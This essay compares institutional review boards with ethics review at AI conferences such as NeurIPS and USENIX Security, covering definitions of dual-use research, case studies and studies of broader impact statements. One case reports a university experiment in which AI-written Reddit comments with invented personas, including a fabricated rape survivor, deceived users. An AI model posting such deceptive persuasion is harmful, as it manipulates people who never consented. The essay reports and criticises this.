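# Can ethics review at AI conferences catch dangerous research? What the record of institutional review boards suggests

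## How ethics review works in medicine and at AI conferences

Ethics review is the examination of research by people outside the project, who ask whether the work could hurt anyone and whether the researchers have done enough to address that risk. In medicine, and in much of psychology and social science, institutional review boards (IRBs), called research ethics committees in many countries, must approve research on human subjects before it starts. Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind most current AI, adopted ethics review much later. The field publishes mainly at large annual conferences. Since 2020, several of these have asked authors to write about the possible harms of their work and have sent some papers to a second set of reviewers for an ethics check.

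It is unclear how much such a check can catch. Some papers are dual-use research, which has a legitimate purpose but could also produce results that do serious harm. Others make AI systems more capable in general, which may carry its own risks. Conferences have been doing ethics review for only about six years, compared with about fifty for IRBs.

### Institutional review boards

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed the course of syphilis in 399 Black men in Alabama, using 201 men without the disease for comparison. It did not get the men's informed consent, and it did not offer the infected men penicillin even after the drug became the treatment of choice. According to CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, the Tuskegee study ended only after the Associated Press reported on it.

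Congress responded in 1974 with the National Research Act, which made review boards a condition of Public Health Service grants for research on people and set up a national commission to work out the principles behind such research. The commission's 1978 Belmont Report set out three principles that still underlie the rules of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Respect for persons means that people choose for themselves whether to take part, and that those who cannot choose get extra protection. Beneficence means minimizing harm and maximizing benefit. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it.

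According to HHS's *Belmont Report* page, fourteen other federal departments and agencies joined HHS in 1991 in adopting one set of regulations, which is why they are called the Common Rule. The agencies revised the rule in 2017, and that version still applies, although the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that AI and the growth of health data have again raised questions about its protections.

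The rule, *Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) in the Code of Federal Regulations, covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates. A human subject is a living person whom the researcher studies through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information or samples the researcher uses. An engineer who finds a faster way to train a neural network has no human subjects in this sense, so an IRB has no role in the project.

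A researcher who does have human subjects writes a protocol, which is a plan of what will happen to them and at what risk. It can take one of three routes:

- **Exempt.** The rule lists eight categories of study that mostly escape review. They include ordinary classroom research, surveys that record no identities, and taste tests of food. Reuse of publicly available personal data is on the list too, which matters for machine learning, since so many of its datasets come from the public web. A few exemptions still require a limited check by the board, mostly on privacy.
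- **Expedited.** This route is for kinds of research on a government list, provided that the study carries no more than minimal risk, roughly the risk of daily life or a routine check-up. Taking a small blood sample from a healthy adult is typical. The chair or an experienced member can approve the study without a meeting but cannot turn it down. Only the full board can do that.
- **Full board.** Everything else, such as a trial of a new drug, goes to a meeting. The board must have at least five members, among them a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution. Most of the members must attend, and most of those present must vote in favor.

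The board checks the study against a fixed list of criteria, and the study must meet all that apply. The researchers must have minimized the risks to subjects, and the remaining risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits and knowledge. The researchers must also select subjects fairly, obtain proper consent and, where appropriate, plan how to monitor safety and protect privacy. These criteria concern the subjects, and under the rule, boards are supposed to leave aside the long-range effects of the knowledge the study produces.

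A board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. If it rejects the study, it must give written reasons and let the researcher respond. University officials may block a study the board has approved, but they cannot authorize one without the board's approval. After approval, the board reviews riskier studies at least once a year, and it can suspend any study that violates the board's conditions or causes unexpected serious harm. When several American institutions run a federally funded study together, they generally rely on a single IRB.

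*Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, puts the number of boards at about 2,300, run by about 1,800 organizations. Most boards are at universities, but independent boards, which belong to no research institution, reviewed 48 percent of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012.

### The path of a paper through NeurIPS

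The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the largest AI conferences, and its organizers have published unusually frank accounts of their ethics review. Suppose a research group builds a system that can copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of recording and submits a paper about it to NeurIPS in 2026.

Under the main handbook of NeurIPS (2026), authors must attach a checklist with questions about reproducibility, research ethics and the work's effects on society. They should consider possible harms and may discuss them anywhere in the paper. By the time they submit, the system already exists, and they may have posted the paper online as a preprint, which the conference allows.

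Several reviewers then judge the paper, and an area chair oversees them and recommends a decision. Reviewers had from May 29 to June 25 under the NeurIPS (2026) calendar. If the paper may violate the conference's Code of Ethics, any reviewer or the area chair can raise an ethics flag, which sends it to ethics review. If nobody raises one, the voice-copying paper will normally go through the review process without any specialist looking at its ethics.

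If someone does, the paper goes to volunteer ethics reviewers. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked each reviewer to take up to five papers between July 6 and July 20, with an emergency period until August 13 for late requests. Under NeurIPS's *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines* (2024), a flag is a claim that a problem exists, and the ethics reviewer has to confirm or refute it. For the voice system, the reviewer would judge how real the danger of fraud by impersonation is and whether the authors have done enough about it. The reviewer can also raise concerns that nobody flagged and suggest further safeguards, such as releasing the code only under restrictions. The authors do not have to remove the risk completely.

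The authors see the ethics reviewers' comments, without names, and can reply. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair take the comments into account, but the program committee, made up of reviewers, area chairs and program chairs, decides which papers to accept. In extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality. Area chairs had to finish their first assessments by July 22, only two days after the main period for ethics reviews closed.

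The public does not learn which papers were flagged. If the conference accepts the voice paper, its authors can choose whether to publish the ethics review.

### NeurIPS from 2020 to 2026

The written rules were stricter at first. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required every submission to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. It also allowed rejection on ethical grounds, for instance if a paper's primary purpose was harm or injury. Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), a reviewer's flag led to ethics review only if the area chair shared the concern. Michael Littman, one of the organizers, said in VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from the ethics reviewers to be accepted.

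That first year was a pilot. A pool of 22 ethics reviewers saw only the 13 flagged papers that had also received strong technical reviews. The conference rejected four of these and accepted seven on condition of changes, according to the program chairs' report, quoted in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021). The blogger could not tell what criteria had led to the rejections, and worried that a conference might turn papers away because it disliked their questions or results.

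In 2021 the program chairs replaced the separate impact statement with the checklist. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how to discuss it. The chairs put the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see the questions while writing. Authors could answer "no" to some questions. The chairs also stated that ethics reviewers had no authority to reject papers, a clear change from what Littman had described a year earlier.

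The ethics review at NeurIPS grew in 2021. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that they had recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them to every flagged paper, including papers with little chance of acceptance. Reviewing those papers suited the chairs' aim of educating authors and prompting reflection, but it would waste reviewers' time if the aim were to filter papers. The program chairs rejected one paper from the main track on ethical grounds that year.

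The NeurIPS 2022 chairs worked on consistency and released a provisional code of ethics. They also had to consider whether to require IRB approval, because reviewers kept raising questions about consent and oversight in papers that used data about people. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) explained in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that the conference decided against requiring it because access to IRBs varies so much between countries.

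NeurIPS adopted its full Code of Ethics in April 2023, and 396 people signed up as ethics reviewers that year, according to the ethics chairs of NeurIPS (2023). Part of the Code covers fair pay for participants, consent and privacy, which would be familiar to an IRB member. The rest deals with effects on society, under headings such as safety, security, surveillance and deception. Most of this second part calls on authors to consider or communicate a risk. The Code contains few outright bans, and the clearest is on research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) describe education and disclosure as a large part of the purpose.

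The 2026 process keeps this structure. Ethics review at NeurIPS is now much larger and considerably milder than it was in the pilot. The current NeurIPS handbook lists penalties for violating the Code, up to revoking a paper's publication and informing the authors' institutions. But the ethics chairs describe the review itself as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and they say that when papers were rejected on ethical grounds in the past, their authors received guidance and an invitation to resubmit.

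Other venues use variants of this process. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) sorts concerns into similar categories, such as privacy and legal compliance, and sends plagiarism and other integrity cases straight to the program chairs. In 2023, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) prioritized ethics review for papers that averaged above 4.5 out of 10 in technical review, and took up lower-scoring papers only if they came under consideration for acceptance. At venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), reviewers and editors must justify a flag in writing, and ethics chairs make an initial assessment before they assign a full review (Alikhani and Prabhakaran, 2024, *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*).

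### How far the comparison holds

| | Institutional review board | Ethics review at NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | People who take part in a study, or whose private data or samples the researchers use | The same people, plus anyone whom later uses of the work could harm |
| What reviewers examine | The plan for a study | A finished paper, and mainly the concern that someone flagged |
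| When | Before the research starts, and again during riskier studies | After the research, during a few weeks of peer review |
| Who reviews | A standing board of at least five, including a non-scientist and an outsider | Volunteer ethics reviewers, who advise the program committee |
| Legal force | Federal regulation: covered research cannot start without approval | None: the conference controls only what it publishes |

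Despite these differences, conference ethics reviewers work much like IRBs, especially university ones. In both cases a few people, most of whom have other jobs, apply broad principles to very varied research and depend heavily on what the researchers tell them. The resulting weaknesses should therefore appear in both places, and scholars have studied them in IRBs for decades. Soon after the NeurIPS pilot, Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) noted in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that assessments can vary widely even when the question is as well defined as harm to human subjects. Effects on the whole of society are harder to assess, so there is little reason to expect reviewers at a conference that asks about them to agree more.

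The comparison is looser on power and timing. An IRB reviews a study before anyone has taken part and can stop it. A conference reviews the work after the experiments are over and the code exists, and if it rejects a paper, the authors can publish elsewhere. So we can probably learn more about conferences from the failures of IRBs than from their successes. Ethics reviewers could easily repeat a board's poor judgment, but a board's success may depend on a power to halt research that no conference has.

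Non-exempt research under the Common Rule goes to a review board whether or not anyone is worried about it, while a conference paper gets an ethics review mainly because somebody noticed a problem.

### Two kinds of mistake

People who screen many items for a few bad ones can make two kinds of mistake. At an airport scanner, a harmless bag that staff pull aside is a false positive, and a knife they miss is a false negative. If 10 bags in every 10,000 contain a knife, the base rate is one in a thousand. Staff who catch nine knives out of ten and wrongly stop one harmless bag in a hundred will find nine of those knives but also search about 100 harmless bags. They will have judged 99 percent of all bags correctly, but only about one search in twelve will turn up a knife. If knives were rarer, an even smaller share of searches would find one.

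At a conference that is looking for dangerous research, a false positive is a harmless paper that someone flags, and a false negative is a dangerous paper that everyone misses. The base rate is the share of all submissions that are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues used "false positive" and "false negative" more loosely, for ethical issues of any kind, and they found both in 2021. They could see the false positives among the flagged papers, but they could not count the false negatives because nobody knew what the reviewers had missed. The chairs found some only by searching the submissions late in the process for keywords, such as the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn.

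## Deciding which research counts as dangerous

Program committees have no agreed definition of a dangerous paper, so nobody can say whether a flag was a false positive or estimate what share of submissions are dangerous. If every paper that someone could abuse counts as dangerous, most flags will be correct, but reviewers will have to flag much of the field. If only papers that could contribute to mass casualties count, reviewers will be looking for a handful among thousands.

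### Four kinds of harm

Research can hurt the people it studies. The Tuskegee study is the extreme case. In machine learning, the problem is more often that someone's photographs or posts ended up in a dataset without their consent. To judge such harm, a reviewer needs to know what the researchers did and to whom.

Research can also hurt bystanders while it is going on. The Encore project, published in 2015, measured internet censorship by having the browsers of ordinary web visitors, who had not signed up to take part, try to load sites that might be blocked. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, lists Encore among the incidents that drew the computer security field into debates about ethics, because it raised concerns about users in countries with repressive governments.

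In other cases the project itself harms nobody, but someone later misuses the published results. Sri Ramulu, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ethics in Computer Security Research* that a better method for finding software flaws helps developers but could also help attackers. The reviewer has to guess who will use the result, what else they would need to do harm, and whether they could have done it without the result.

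The fourth kind is the cumulative advance of AI capabilities. A paper that introduces a slightly better training method makes AI systems slightly more capable. If very capable systems are dangerous, each such paper adds a little to the danger, but none adds enough to look alarming. NeurIPS acknowledged in its 2023 guidelines that real-world impact is hard to attribute to any one paper because it often comes from the combined progress of many.

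The three systems of review cover these harms very unevenly.

| Kind of harm | IRBs | NeurIPS risk categories (2024) | Security conferences' rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| To people studied | Yes, their main job | Yes: human subjects, privacy and consent | Yes |
| To bystanders during the research | Barely | Only where another category happens to fit | Yes |
| From misuse of published results | No | Yes: safety and security, deception, surveillance | Yes, especially for newly found vulnerabilities |
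| From the cumulative advance of capabilities | No | No category for it | Not a usual concern |

IRBs barely consider risks to people outside a study, because their approval criteria concern risks to subjects. The 1981 version of the federal rule did require procedures for reporting unexpected problems that put "subjects and others" at risk (HHS 1981), so IRBs consider bystanders mainly after something has gone wrong. In 2022, HHS's advisory committee on human research protections noted that the regulations do not explicitly protect people who are affected by research but are not its subjects.

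The NeurIPS list is much wider. In 2024, NeurIPS gave its ethics reviewers eight areas of risk, which also included data quality, discrimination and environmental impact. The list has no threshold for how serious a problem has to be, so it covers both a dataset with too few photographs of older people and a guidance system for a weapon. The 2023 list of possible harms included threats to people's livelihoods through automation, to which a great many machine learning papers could plausibly contribute slightly.

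Security conferences have the broadest rules on how researchers behave. Much of the field's thinking goes back to the Menlo Report, which in the early 2010s adapted the Belmont principles to computing, where an experiment can affect many people who are not its subjects. (The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it.) Although the conferences' rules go well beyond human subjects, many authors still describe ethics in the terms an IRB would use. Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four leading security conferences published in 2024. Where authors discussed ethics, they concentrated on board approval, protection of human subjects and responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities, and they rarely weighed harms against benefits.

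### Why IRBs ignore long-range effects

IRBs do not consider the third and fourth kinds of harm because of an instruction in federal regulation. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, which covers how boards weigh risks against benefits and knowledge, they should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" among the risks. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, gives the effect of research on public policy as an example. *AI and the "downstream" risks of research*, from PRIM&R, a professional body for people who run research protections, notes that the Food and Drug Administration's rules contain the same instruction.

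Suppose psychologists want to find out which of ten messages best persuades people to reveal a password. A review board can ask whether the volunteers will feel humiliated and whether the researchers will store the passwords safely. It can also treat the knowledge gained as a reason to approve the study, but it cannot weigh against approval the frauds that criminals might commit with the winning message.

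The clause goes back to the national commission that wrote the Belmont Report. The commission said in its recommendations on IRBs, printed in the Federal Register (1978), that long-range effects might well matter to an institution deciding whether to allow such research on its premises, and that the board could advise the institution in those cases. The regulation kept the prohibition but left out the sentence about advice. It also doesn't require university officials to consider long-range effects when deciding whether to block an approved study.

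HHS gave little argument for the clause in 1981. A few commentators had called it unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others had supported it. The department replied that boards should consider only the risks and benefits of conducting the research. The complaints about neighboring criteria are more informative. One commentator objected that weighing risks against benefits takes a value judgment, which different boards would make differently. Others thought that boards lacked the expertise to assess research methods and might threaten academic freedom if they tried. These objections apply even more strongly to judging a study's effects on society twenty years later.

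In PRIM&R's *Taking seriously the downstream risks of research*, Elisa Hurley, then head of the organization, also named academic freedom as the traditional reason for tolerating such risks. In a comment under the post, a reader reported learning at a PRIM&R meeting that some IRB staff would regard research as harmful if it could support the value of gun control. A board allowed to reject studies for their consequences could also reject them for political reasons, which the clause prevents.

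The rule's critics object mainly that it treats benefits and risks differently. HHS's advisory committee pointed out that a board may count benefits to everyone but risks only to the subjects. The committee thought this favors AI research, because the most important harms of that research fall on groups. It expected most boards to read the rule as excluding even the harm that profiling does to a group. It concluded that much AI research complies with the rules without adequately protecting the people involved.

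The commenter on Hurley's post argued that boards could get around the clause because they must weigh the importance of the knowledge a study will produce. That importance could be negative if the foreseeable result is that people lose benefits or go to prison. The argument is clever, but it would bring back every disagreement the clause was meant to avoid. The advisory committee thought many of the harms reached beyond any single institution and were better addressed at the federal level rather than left entirely to IRBs, since local rules would be inconsistent. It asked HHS to consider harms to groups when deciding which AI projects to fund.

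Deleting the clause would not do much for AI research in any case, since projects without human subjects would still never reach a board.

The clause does not bind conferences, but it limits what they can learn from IRBs. Fifty years of board decisions provide plenty of evidence on how committees judge risks to participants but very little on how they judge misuse, because boards were instructed not to consider it.

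### What counts as dual use

For misuse, conferences have to look elsewhere for a definition. The oldest sense of "dual use" comes from export control. The European Union applies the term to goods, software and technology with both civilian and military applications. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) argues that this definition fits only some projects in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. A program that writes convincing fraudulent emails, for example, can do harm without having a military use. The paper proposes its own definition.

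Biologists work with a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern". The US government's 2012 policy defined this as life sciences research that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose a significant threat to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The definition is narrow mainly because "directly" rules out results that are many steps away from a weapon and "significant" rules out minor harms.

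The policy supplemented that sentence with two lists. Its oversight rules applied only to work that involved at least one of fifteen listed pathogens and toxins and could have one of seven listed effects, such as making a pathogen easier to transmit. An institution could therefore check the lists before anyone had to make a difficult judgment. The government has since revised the policy, and a 2025 executive order called for a replacement. Hurley described this kind of oversight as an interesting model and a notable exception to the general tolerance of downstream risks.

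Kaffee and colleagues took a different approach and built their definition on intent. Dual use, in their sense, is the malicious reuse of research products whose makers meant no harm. Malicious reuse means applications that harm any group in society, particularly a marginalized one. They exclude two things:

- Unintended side effects, such as a translation program that reproduces gender stereotypes. Nobody is misusing the program.
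- Work whose main use is already harmful. Their example is software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, a judgment that many people in criminal justice would dispute.

They also distinguish violence from sanction, which is roughly harm that those in power regard as justified, such as a legal penalty. Their definition of harm focuses on violence.

The definition grew out of a survey of NLP researchers and practitioners conducted from April to June 2022. Respondents saw a first draft, which covered any task that people could intentionally use for a harmful purpose besides its main one. Fifty-six percent agreed with it, but most found it too vague and wanted to know what "task" and "harmful" meant. About 77 percent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, while 46 percent thought about it often or always. Nearly a third took no steps to prevent misuse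 of their work.

The survey's percentages are rough at best. Only 48 of the 256 people who started it finished, and almost all of those 48 were in Europe or North America. They had answered advertisements on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit, so they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

Respondents rated how vulnerable their own research tasks were to misuse, on a scale from 1 to 5. Among areas with at least three answers, the averages ranged from 2.7 for information retrieval and text mining to 4.3 for applications of NLP, so no area was rated clearly safe. If people apply a definition of this kind to their own work and find the whole field moderately vulnerable, the definition will not help a program committee choose which papers to examine.

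The definition in *Thorny Roses* has no minimum severity, so it covers both software that helps bullies write insults and software that helps terrorists choose a poison. It also depends on the intentions of future users, which neither the author nor the reviewer can observe. Biology's definition depends on how direct and how severe the misuse would be, which a reviewer can at least argue about with the paper in hand. But biology's list of pathogens took decades of experience to write, and machine learning has no equivalent. David Resnik, whom Kaffee and colleagues cite, warned in 2009 that a definition that is too narrow leaves out real dangers, while one that is too broad makes the risks unmanageable. Biology's list risks being too narrow, and the definition in *Thorny Roses* is close to being too broad.

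### Four cases

Four controversies show what research each definition would have caught. None of them concerns the cumulative advance of capabilities, which no single paper can represent. Whether a conference could screen for that at all is a separate problem.

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, of a small American drug-discovery company, and three co-authors published a warning in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The company's software normally avoided toxic molecules. For a talk on how others might misuse such technology, the researchers had made it search for toxic molecules instead, and within hours it had generated thousands, including known chemical weapons. The project had no human subjects, so an IRB would have had nothing to review. The researchers and the journal decided what to reveal.

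The general wording of biology's definition fits this case well, but its list does not, because the fifteen entries are pathogens and biological toxins and the researchers handled neither. The *Thorny Roses* definition fits almost perfectly, because the company had built a tool to make medicines safer and somebody else could use it to cause harm.

It is less clear which paper a reviewer should have stopped. The 2022 article was a warning, and the capability came from earlier, ordinary work on predicting toxicity, which chemists need to avoid poisoning patients. A reviewer who applied the *Thorny Roses* definition to that earlier work would have had to flag every toxicity model. NeurIPS added the example of drug discovery and biochemical weapons to its 2023 guidelines, after it was already widely known.

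In the "Hypocrite Commits" study, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether an attacker could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software. They submitted flawed changes to the developers who maintain the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, without asking the developers' permission. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers did not realize that they were enrolling people in a study, and they contacted their IRB only after someone advised them to during peer review. The board decided that this was not human-subjects research. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper. The researchers withdrew it in 2021, after kernel developers objected.

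Two sets of reviewers looked at the work and both let it through. The paper arguably taught attackers a method, and the *Thorny Roses* definition might have covered it for that reason, but dual use was a side issue. The developers were angry about how the researchers had treated them. The harm to them fell between the first two kinds because they were the targets of the experiment but, in the board's view, not its subjects. Reviewers would have caught the problem if they had asked whether the work had affected anyone without their consent. Security conferences later set up their own ethics committees, partly in response to this case.

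From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested how persuasive AI could be by posting AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The users did not know they were arguing with a machine, and some accounts used invented personal histories, including that of a rape survivor. Sri Ramulu and colleagues cite the experiment as one of several recent studies with ethically ambiguous methods.

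A faculty ethics committee reviewed the project in April 2024, months before the first comment appeared. It called the study exceptionally challenging. In nonbinding advice, it told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, the university announced stricter review, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

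This time the ordinary definition of a human subject worked. The committee recognized the problem before the research began but had no power to insist on a solution. Biology's definition would probably not have covered the study, since better arguments on Reddit fall far short of a significant threat to public health or national security. The *Thorny Roses* definition would have covered it for a different reason, because a propagandist could reuse the findings, and manipulation was among the harms that survey respondents mentioned most. A reviewer thinking only about dual use could have written sensibly about propaganda without mentioning the people the researchers deceived.

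A 2018 paper described algorithms that could distinguish the faces of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, from those of Tibetans and Koreans. China was already holding large numbers of Uyghurs in detention camps and closely watching many others. In 2019 four researchers asked the publisher, Wiley, to retract the paper. Wiley at first decided to keep it, reasoning that the article was about a technology and not an application of it.

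That is close to the reasoning of the long-range-effects clause, and an IRB that followed the clause would have reached much the same conclusion. It could have asked whether the people in the photographs had consented, but harm to the millions of other Uyghurs would have been outside its responsibility. PRIM&R describes a similar dispute over a 2017 study that claimed to recognize sexual orientation from faces. Critics feared it would help regimes that punish homosexuality.

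Both definitions of dual use handle this case badly. Biology's definition covers threats to public health, the environment or national security, but the danger here came from a state's own security policy. The *Thorny Roses* definition should do better because it singles out marginalized groups, but it has two exclusions that an author could use to avoid the question. If the software's main purpose is to identify members of a persecuted minority, its primary use is already harmful, so the work does not count as dual use. And if a government regards the surveillance as lawful, the harm starts to look like a sanction, which the definition also excludes. Kaffee and colleagues surely did not mean to let such work pass, since their respondents often named surveillance and oppression among the harms they feared.

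The NeurIPS categories, though vague, would have covered this paper under both discrimination and human rights. Under the 2023 guidelines, authors should replace a questionable application if it is incidental, for instance by classifying birds instead of ethnic groups, and still mention the possible misuse. If the application is inseparable from the contribution, reviewers should ask whether the scientific merit outweighs the harm. This paper's whole subject is telling ethnic groups apart, so its application could not be replaced.

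## Asking authors to state the harms of their own work

Whatever the definition of danger, someone has to notice that a particular paper meets it. The authors are the obvious people to ask, because they know what their system can do and what they plan to release, and they have spent months on the project, while a reviewer may spend a few hours. But they also have the most to lose from a frank answer.

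### What NeurIPS asked for in 2020

The 2020 broader impact statement, which covered a paper's good and bad effects on society, did not count toward the page limit, so authors could write as much as they liked. If their work was very theoretical, or their method was too general to have a foreseeable application, they could write that the statement did not apply.

The organizers wanted researchers to consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure" as well as the products their work might lead to. Prunkl and colleagues thought AI researchers were well placed to do this because they understand the limits of their methods and can anticipate applications early, giving others time to respond. Such statements could help with screening if researchers disclosed dangers in their papers and reviewers who would otherwise have missed them raised a flag. Reviewers had instructions to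 check whether each statement was adequate.

However, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that NeurIPS promised not to reject a paper solely because of its statement, but also warned that it might reject papers on ethical grounds. An author could reasonably conclude that a candid statement was riskier than an empty one.

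An IRB also starts with the researchers' own account of the risks, but it judges that account by fixed criteria, while NeurIPS had no quality standard for its statements.

### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. Their average length was 169 words and the median was 138. The researchers counted anything over 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter statements by hand. Of all the papers, 185, or 10 percent, had opted out, some with just the words "Not applicable". The opt-out rate was 25 percent among papers on theory and 1 percent among papers on the social aspects of machine learning. So the requirement got nearly everyone to write something, including three quarters of the theorists, who had explicit permission to opt out.

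It is harder to say how many of the statements named a harm. The closest figure is the 80 percent that contained "negative" or a synonym, while 90 percent contained "positive" or a synonym. Ashurst and colleagues call this a crude proxy. It misses statements that describe a harm without using such a word, and it can count words that have nothing to do with harm.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a random sample of 300 statements and sorted the contents by theme, stopping when further statements added little new. Their counts cover benefits as well as harms, so "bias" includes both claims to reduce bias and worries about causing it.

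| Kind of impact | Share of the 300 statements | A benefit that authors claimed | A harm that authors mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | 24% | Correcting skewed datasets | Genetic risk scores that work less well for people without European ancestry |
| Privacy | 19% | Keeping personal data on the user's own device | Cheaper surveillance |
| Environment | 10% | Less energy used in computing | The energy needed to run the method |
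| Employment and work | 6% | Higher productivity | Lost jobs, for instance among community health workers |
| Media | 6% | Detecting fake news | Making it easier to fake images |

The most common theme of all was efficiency, at 30 percent, which authors usually presented as a technical merit.

Nanayakkara and colleagues describe misuse of the technology by malicious people as a recurring theme, but did not count how many statements raised it. In the full set of 1,898 statements, Ashurst and colleagues found the word "malicious" 113 times, so at most 6 percent of the statements used it. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, and "bias" and "biases" together 641 times. Authors can describe misuse in other words, so the share of statements that discussed it is probably higher than 6 percent. But these figures suggest that authors thought more readily about harms their field already discussed a lot, such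 as bias, than about deliberate abuse.

When authors did mention misuse, their statements were often too general to help a reviewer. One paper on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and error, described its benefits and then added that its method, like any other of its kind, might have military uses. This is equally true of every other paper on reinforcement learning. A paper on reconstructing 3D human bodies from images argued that it only improved on existing capabilities and so was unlikely to make misuse easier. Almost any author could write the same, so harm that accumulates over many small improvements goes unnoticed.

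The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. The statement is a good example of disclosure, but the conference readily accepted the paper despite the model's many possible misuses, and gave it one of its best paper awards.

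### An hour or two of work

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020) surveyed 50 researchers about writing broader impact statements, in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*. About three quarters had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84 percent wrote it without help from anyone outside the team. More than three quarters believed that the conference had ignored the statements when choosing papers, and nearly 90 percent found it unclear how reviewers would assess them.

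The survey is small, and its respondents volunteered through mailing lists, Slack channels and social media, so the percentages are rough. The comments are more useful. Some respondents valued being made to think about the effects of their research. Others felt unqualified, or treated the statement as paperwork. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one wrote. Another expected statements to become a formality, since authors could look at previous years' papers for inspiration.

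The same problems occur outside machine learning. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British pilot in which nanoscientists applying for grants had to list the possible environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none addressed future effects on society. The applicants said afterward that they had felt unqualified for the task. Those who did better had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

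### The checklist

In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, which narrowed the question to whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Authors were no longer tempted to fill the space with benefits, but their answers were also less informative, because a "yes" meant only that the paper discussed such effects somewhere. That discussion now counted toward the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for it and other new requirements, but authors could use the page for something else.

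*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* is a qualitative analysis of 231 impact statements from that year and all the public ethics reviews. It looks at whether authors wrote as though they could do something about the harms they named, and whom they held responsible for preventing them. This matters for screening because a reviewer needs to know what the authors themselves will do. In the 2020 sample, 24 percent of statements indicated who should act, and those named included companies, policymakers, other researchers and the authors themselves.

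The 2021 results cannot show whether the checklist made authors more candid. NeurIPS encouraged statements that year but did not require them, so the people who wrote one were probably already more willing to discuss harm. Authors could also now scatter the discussion through the paper, which made their disclosures harder to track, as Ashurst and colleagues warned.

### Compulsory ethics sections at USENIX Security

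Security researchers have more practice than most at thinking about attackers, but few wrote about ethics while it was optional. Hantke and colleagues searched papers from the four leading security conferences for terms such as "ethical considerations" and "review board", and found that 22 percent of the 2024 papers contained at least one. Sri Ramulu and colleagues found that authors who discussed ethics in that year's papers mostly reported approvals and vulnerability disclosure and seldom weighed harms against benefits.

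That preference is understandable, because a reviewer can verify a board's approval or a warning to a software company by asking for the correspondence. Whether a new attack will do more good than harm is a matter of judgment, and researchers interviewed by Sri Ramulu and colleagues described relying on instinct, earlier papers and personal experience. But IRB approval, though easier to check, is less useful here because it gives almost no information about how the work could be misused.

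In 2025 the USENIX Security Symposium became the first of the four conferences to require an ethics section in every paper. Many authors missed the change. The program chairs rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7 percent) for breaking the submission policies, according to their report, quoted in *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025). Of these, 245 came in the first of the year's two submission cycles and 105 in the second.

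These figures cover every breach of the policies, so at most 350 papers failed because of a missing ethics section. Hantke and colleagues report a first-cycle rejection rate of over 20 percent, which they attribute primarily to missing ethics sections. If "primarily" means more than half, between 123 and 245 papers failed for that reason in the first cycle. Neither source gives an exact count or any reasons for the second cycle's rejections.

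The rate fell between the cycles. If 245 papers made up more than 20 percent of the first cycle, the second cycle's rate was at most about 9 percent. The instructions had also become clearer. In the summary of changes in its August 2024 call, USENIX (2024) mentioned only an "extra page to discuss ethics considerations". It described the discussion as mandatory in a later version, and eventually specified that ethics needed its own section just before the references. The rate probably fell because authors had read the rules, since it seems unlikely that their research became more ethical within a few months.

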